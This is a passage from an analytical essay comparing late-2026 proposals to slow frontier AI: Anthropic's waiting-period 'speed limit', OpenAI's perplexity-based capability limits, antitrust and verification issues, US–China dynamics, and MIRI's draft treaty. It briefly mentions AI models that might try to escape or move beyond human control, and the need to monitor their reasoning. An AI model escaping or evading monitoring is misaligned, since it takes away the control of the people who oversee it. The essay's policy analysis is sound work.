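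3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. The evaluators provide verification, and the other two agreements wouldn't be worth much without it. Amodei doesn't think the steps have to come strictly in order.

His essay of 30 November outlines a law based on five principles. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the wording. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to give evaluators employee-like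 access. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of AI to build better AI. The last principle, pacing, would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei calls the limit a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety research, so researchers could use the new model to study risks during the wait.

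The comparison with a control rod is a good one, because the wait matters more as AI becomes more useful for research. During the wait, researchers keep working with the old model. If the new one would make them k times as fast, a wait of w months delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/k)

provided the work takes longer than the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a three-month wait causes a delay of a month and a half. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 2.7 months. The rule therefore costs little while AI helps only a little, and takes effect when progress threatens to run away.

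Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates the effect over several generations. In his group's model, the 60–90 day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. This would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

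In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they suggest that a modest rule about how companies use AI in research could matter more than a pause in training.

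### OpenAI's limits and how it would measure them

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki was already hoping in September for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards. On 22 November, he proposed a way to set those standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

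To calculate perplexity, researchers show the model text that it has not trained on. At each point they record the probability, p, that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

so a lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that OpenAI published alongside the abilities that appeared. The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

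| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.68–0.7 | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which | 50–51% |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. It also supports using a general measure, since a test for a particular danger can't detect an ability no one thought to test for. He warns that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and expects monitoring to improve too slowly to keep up.

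He himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Companies use different training data and test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses progress after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. And because no text is perfectly predictable, there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows it. As models approach it, small improvements may represent larger and larger gains in intelligence.

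The most serious of these problems is that perplexity doesn't capture later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all the progress made between the two models. A company close to the limit could move its computing power from pretraining to later training, so perplexity could work only as one measure among several.

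Comparing scores between companies looks easier. Models that divide the same text into different tokens get different scores, but researchers can correct for this by scoring per character instead of per token. An outside body could also keep the test text secret and run the test itself. OpenAI currently calculates its scores with internal code, and outsiders can't check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

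Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included the idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. People could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor their models.

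These ideas are less developed than Amodei's waiting period. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a developer that promised to stop would be committing to little. Altman and Brockman leave open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do.

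A weakness of the thresholds that OpenAI and Amodei want is that they depend on good safety tests. Rodriguez adds that a checkpoint usually applies once a model is already close to dangerous, when thieves could steal it or it might try to escape. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe, but developers can partly get around it with more efficient methods, so regulators would have to lower it over time.

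### Is an agreement legal, fair and possible to check?

Competition law is an obstacle to any private deal. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products could be one. A concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public. Under30CEO (2026), a business website, raises the antitrust question about Pachocki's limits, and Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging".

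The best answer to the competition-law problem is to have the government set the limit. Companies that each obey a law haven't made a deal with one another, and US law generally lets them lobby together for such a law. Congress could also exempt particular safety agreements. Even without new law, publishing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates.

**Rules can favour the companies that already lead.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop AI. Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day the essay came out, according to Gupta, so investors apparently didn't expect it to hurt the company, though prices move for many reasons.

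Thresholds can protect small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than most start-ups use to train a model. A shared limit on capability may even help followers, who can catch up with the leader while it waits. Compliance costs are more likely to protect incumbents, because a challenger must pay them as soon as it reaches the frontier. The objection that rules favor incumbents is a good reason to keep paperwork light and to let people outside the industry write the rules.

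Amodei's plan also includes some checks on a weak or captured regulator. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. The FRONTIER Act is less clear about the states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one clause would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but that a sponsor says more protective state laws would survive. Lifland accepts that letting officials block models would involve disputed judgments and "many huge problems", but prefers it to letting companies judge their own risks.

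**Developers can't rely on each other's promises unless they can check them.** Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that Trump called "morally binding", which Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* contrasts with legal enforceability. Several companies have also weakened their own safety pledges. But imperfect verification can still be enough. In the assurance game, it only has to make the others' compliance likely enough for each developer to wait too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a larger penalty can partly make up for missed violations.

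Some promises are easier to check than others. Inspectors can see a large data centre, and an embedded evaluator can learn when a training run starts. It is harder to tell whether thousands of AI agents are doing safety research or capability research, particularly since the two overlap. The waiting period depends on this distinction because it exempts safety work. It would be simplest to enforce if companies kept the new model out of their main research systems and ran the exempt work separately.

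**China would not be bound by a US law.** Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. This argument works well for a wait of two or three months, but a delay of several years would use up any plausible lead unless China also slowed down.

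Amodei wants more time, but Freedom Bunker reports that he estimates the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even a wait of an extra year or two would probably use up the whole lead, so he needs either much stricter chip controls or an agreement with China.

### Slow down, or stop and negotiate?

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He would therefore let development continue under conditions, and add international agreements where possible.

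Lifland wants the reverse order. The US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the US could be enough. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years, even with AI's help, and that no US lead will last that long. If he is right, an international agreement is close to essential, but if Amodei is right, the US could do most of the work alone, and a failed pause would waste some of the lead it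 needed.

They may also be making different assumptions about how China would respond. If China's leaders would wait provided that the US did, a pause would be convincing evidence that the US isn't trying to trick them, because the US would be giving up progress. If they would race regardless, the pause gives away part of the US lead. Lifland's fallback limits this loss, as long as the US can tell that talks have failed before China catches up. But each month of a pause also weakens the American negotiating position, since China has less reason to make concessions as the US lead shrinks. Keeping the lead has a drawback too, because Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt a promise to stop from a country that is still speeding ahead.

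The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, has drafted the kind of treaty that such talks might produce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what experts think GPT-4 required, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would also track AI chips and keep all but small groups in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

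The treaty suits a prisoner's dilemma much better than a voluntary pledge does, because it is designed for parties that don't trust each other. Its limits on training would also stop a company from using a loophole in one country's law. But it would halt progress at the frontier for as long as superintelligence remains unsafe, and it would impose controls on research that many scientists would find intolerable. The institute accepts that the political will doesn't yet exist, and that better training methods could make the limits less effective. The longer a ban on large training runs lasts, the more likely someone is to find a way to build dangerous AI with small ones.

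US politics doesn't clearly favour any of these plans. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections improved the chances of some AI safety law, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions, as The Business Times notes in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A law requiring embedded evaluators and a short waiting period seems more achievable in 2027 than a ban. It would also give inspectors experience they would need for a longer pause.
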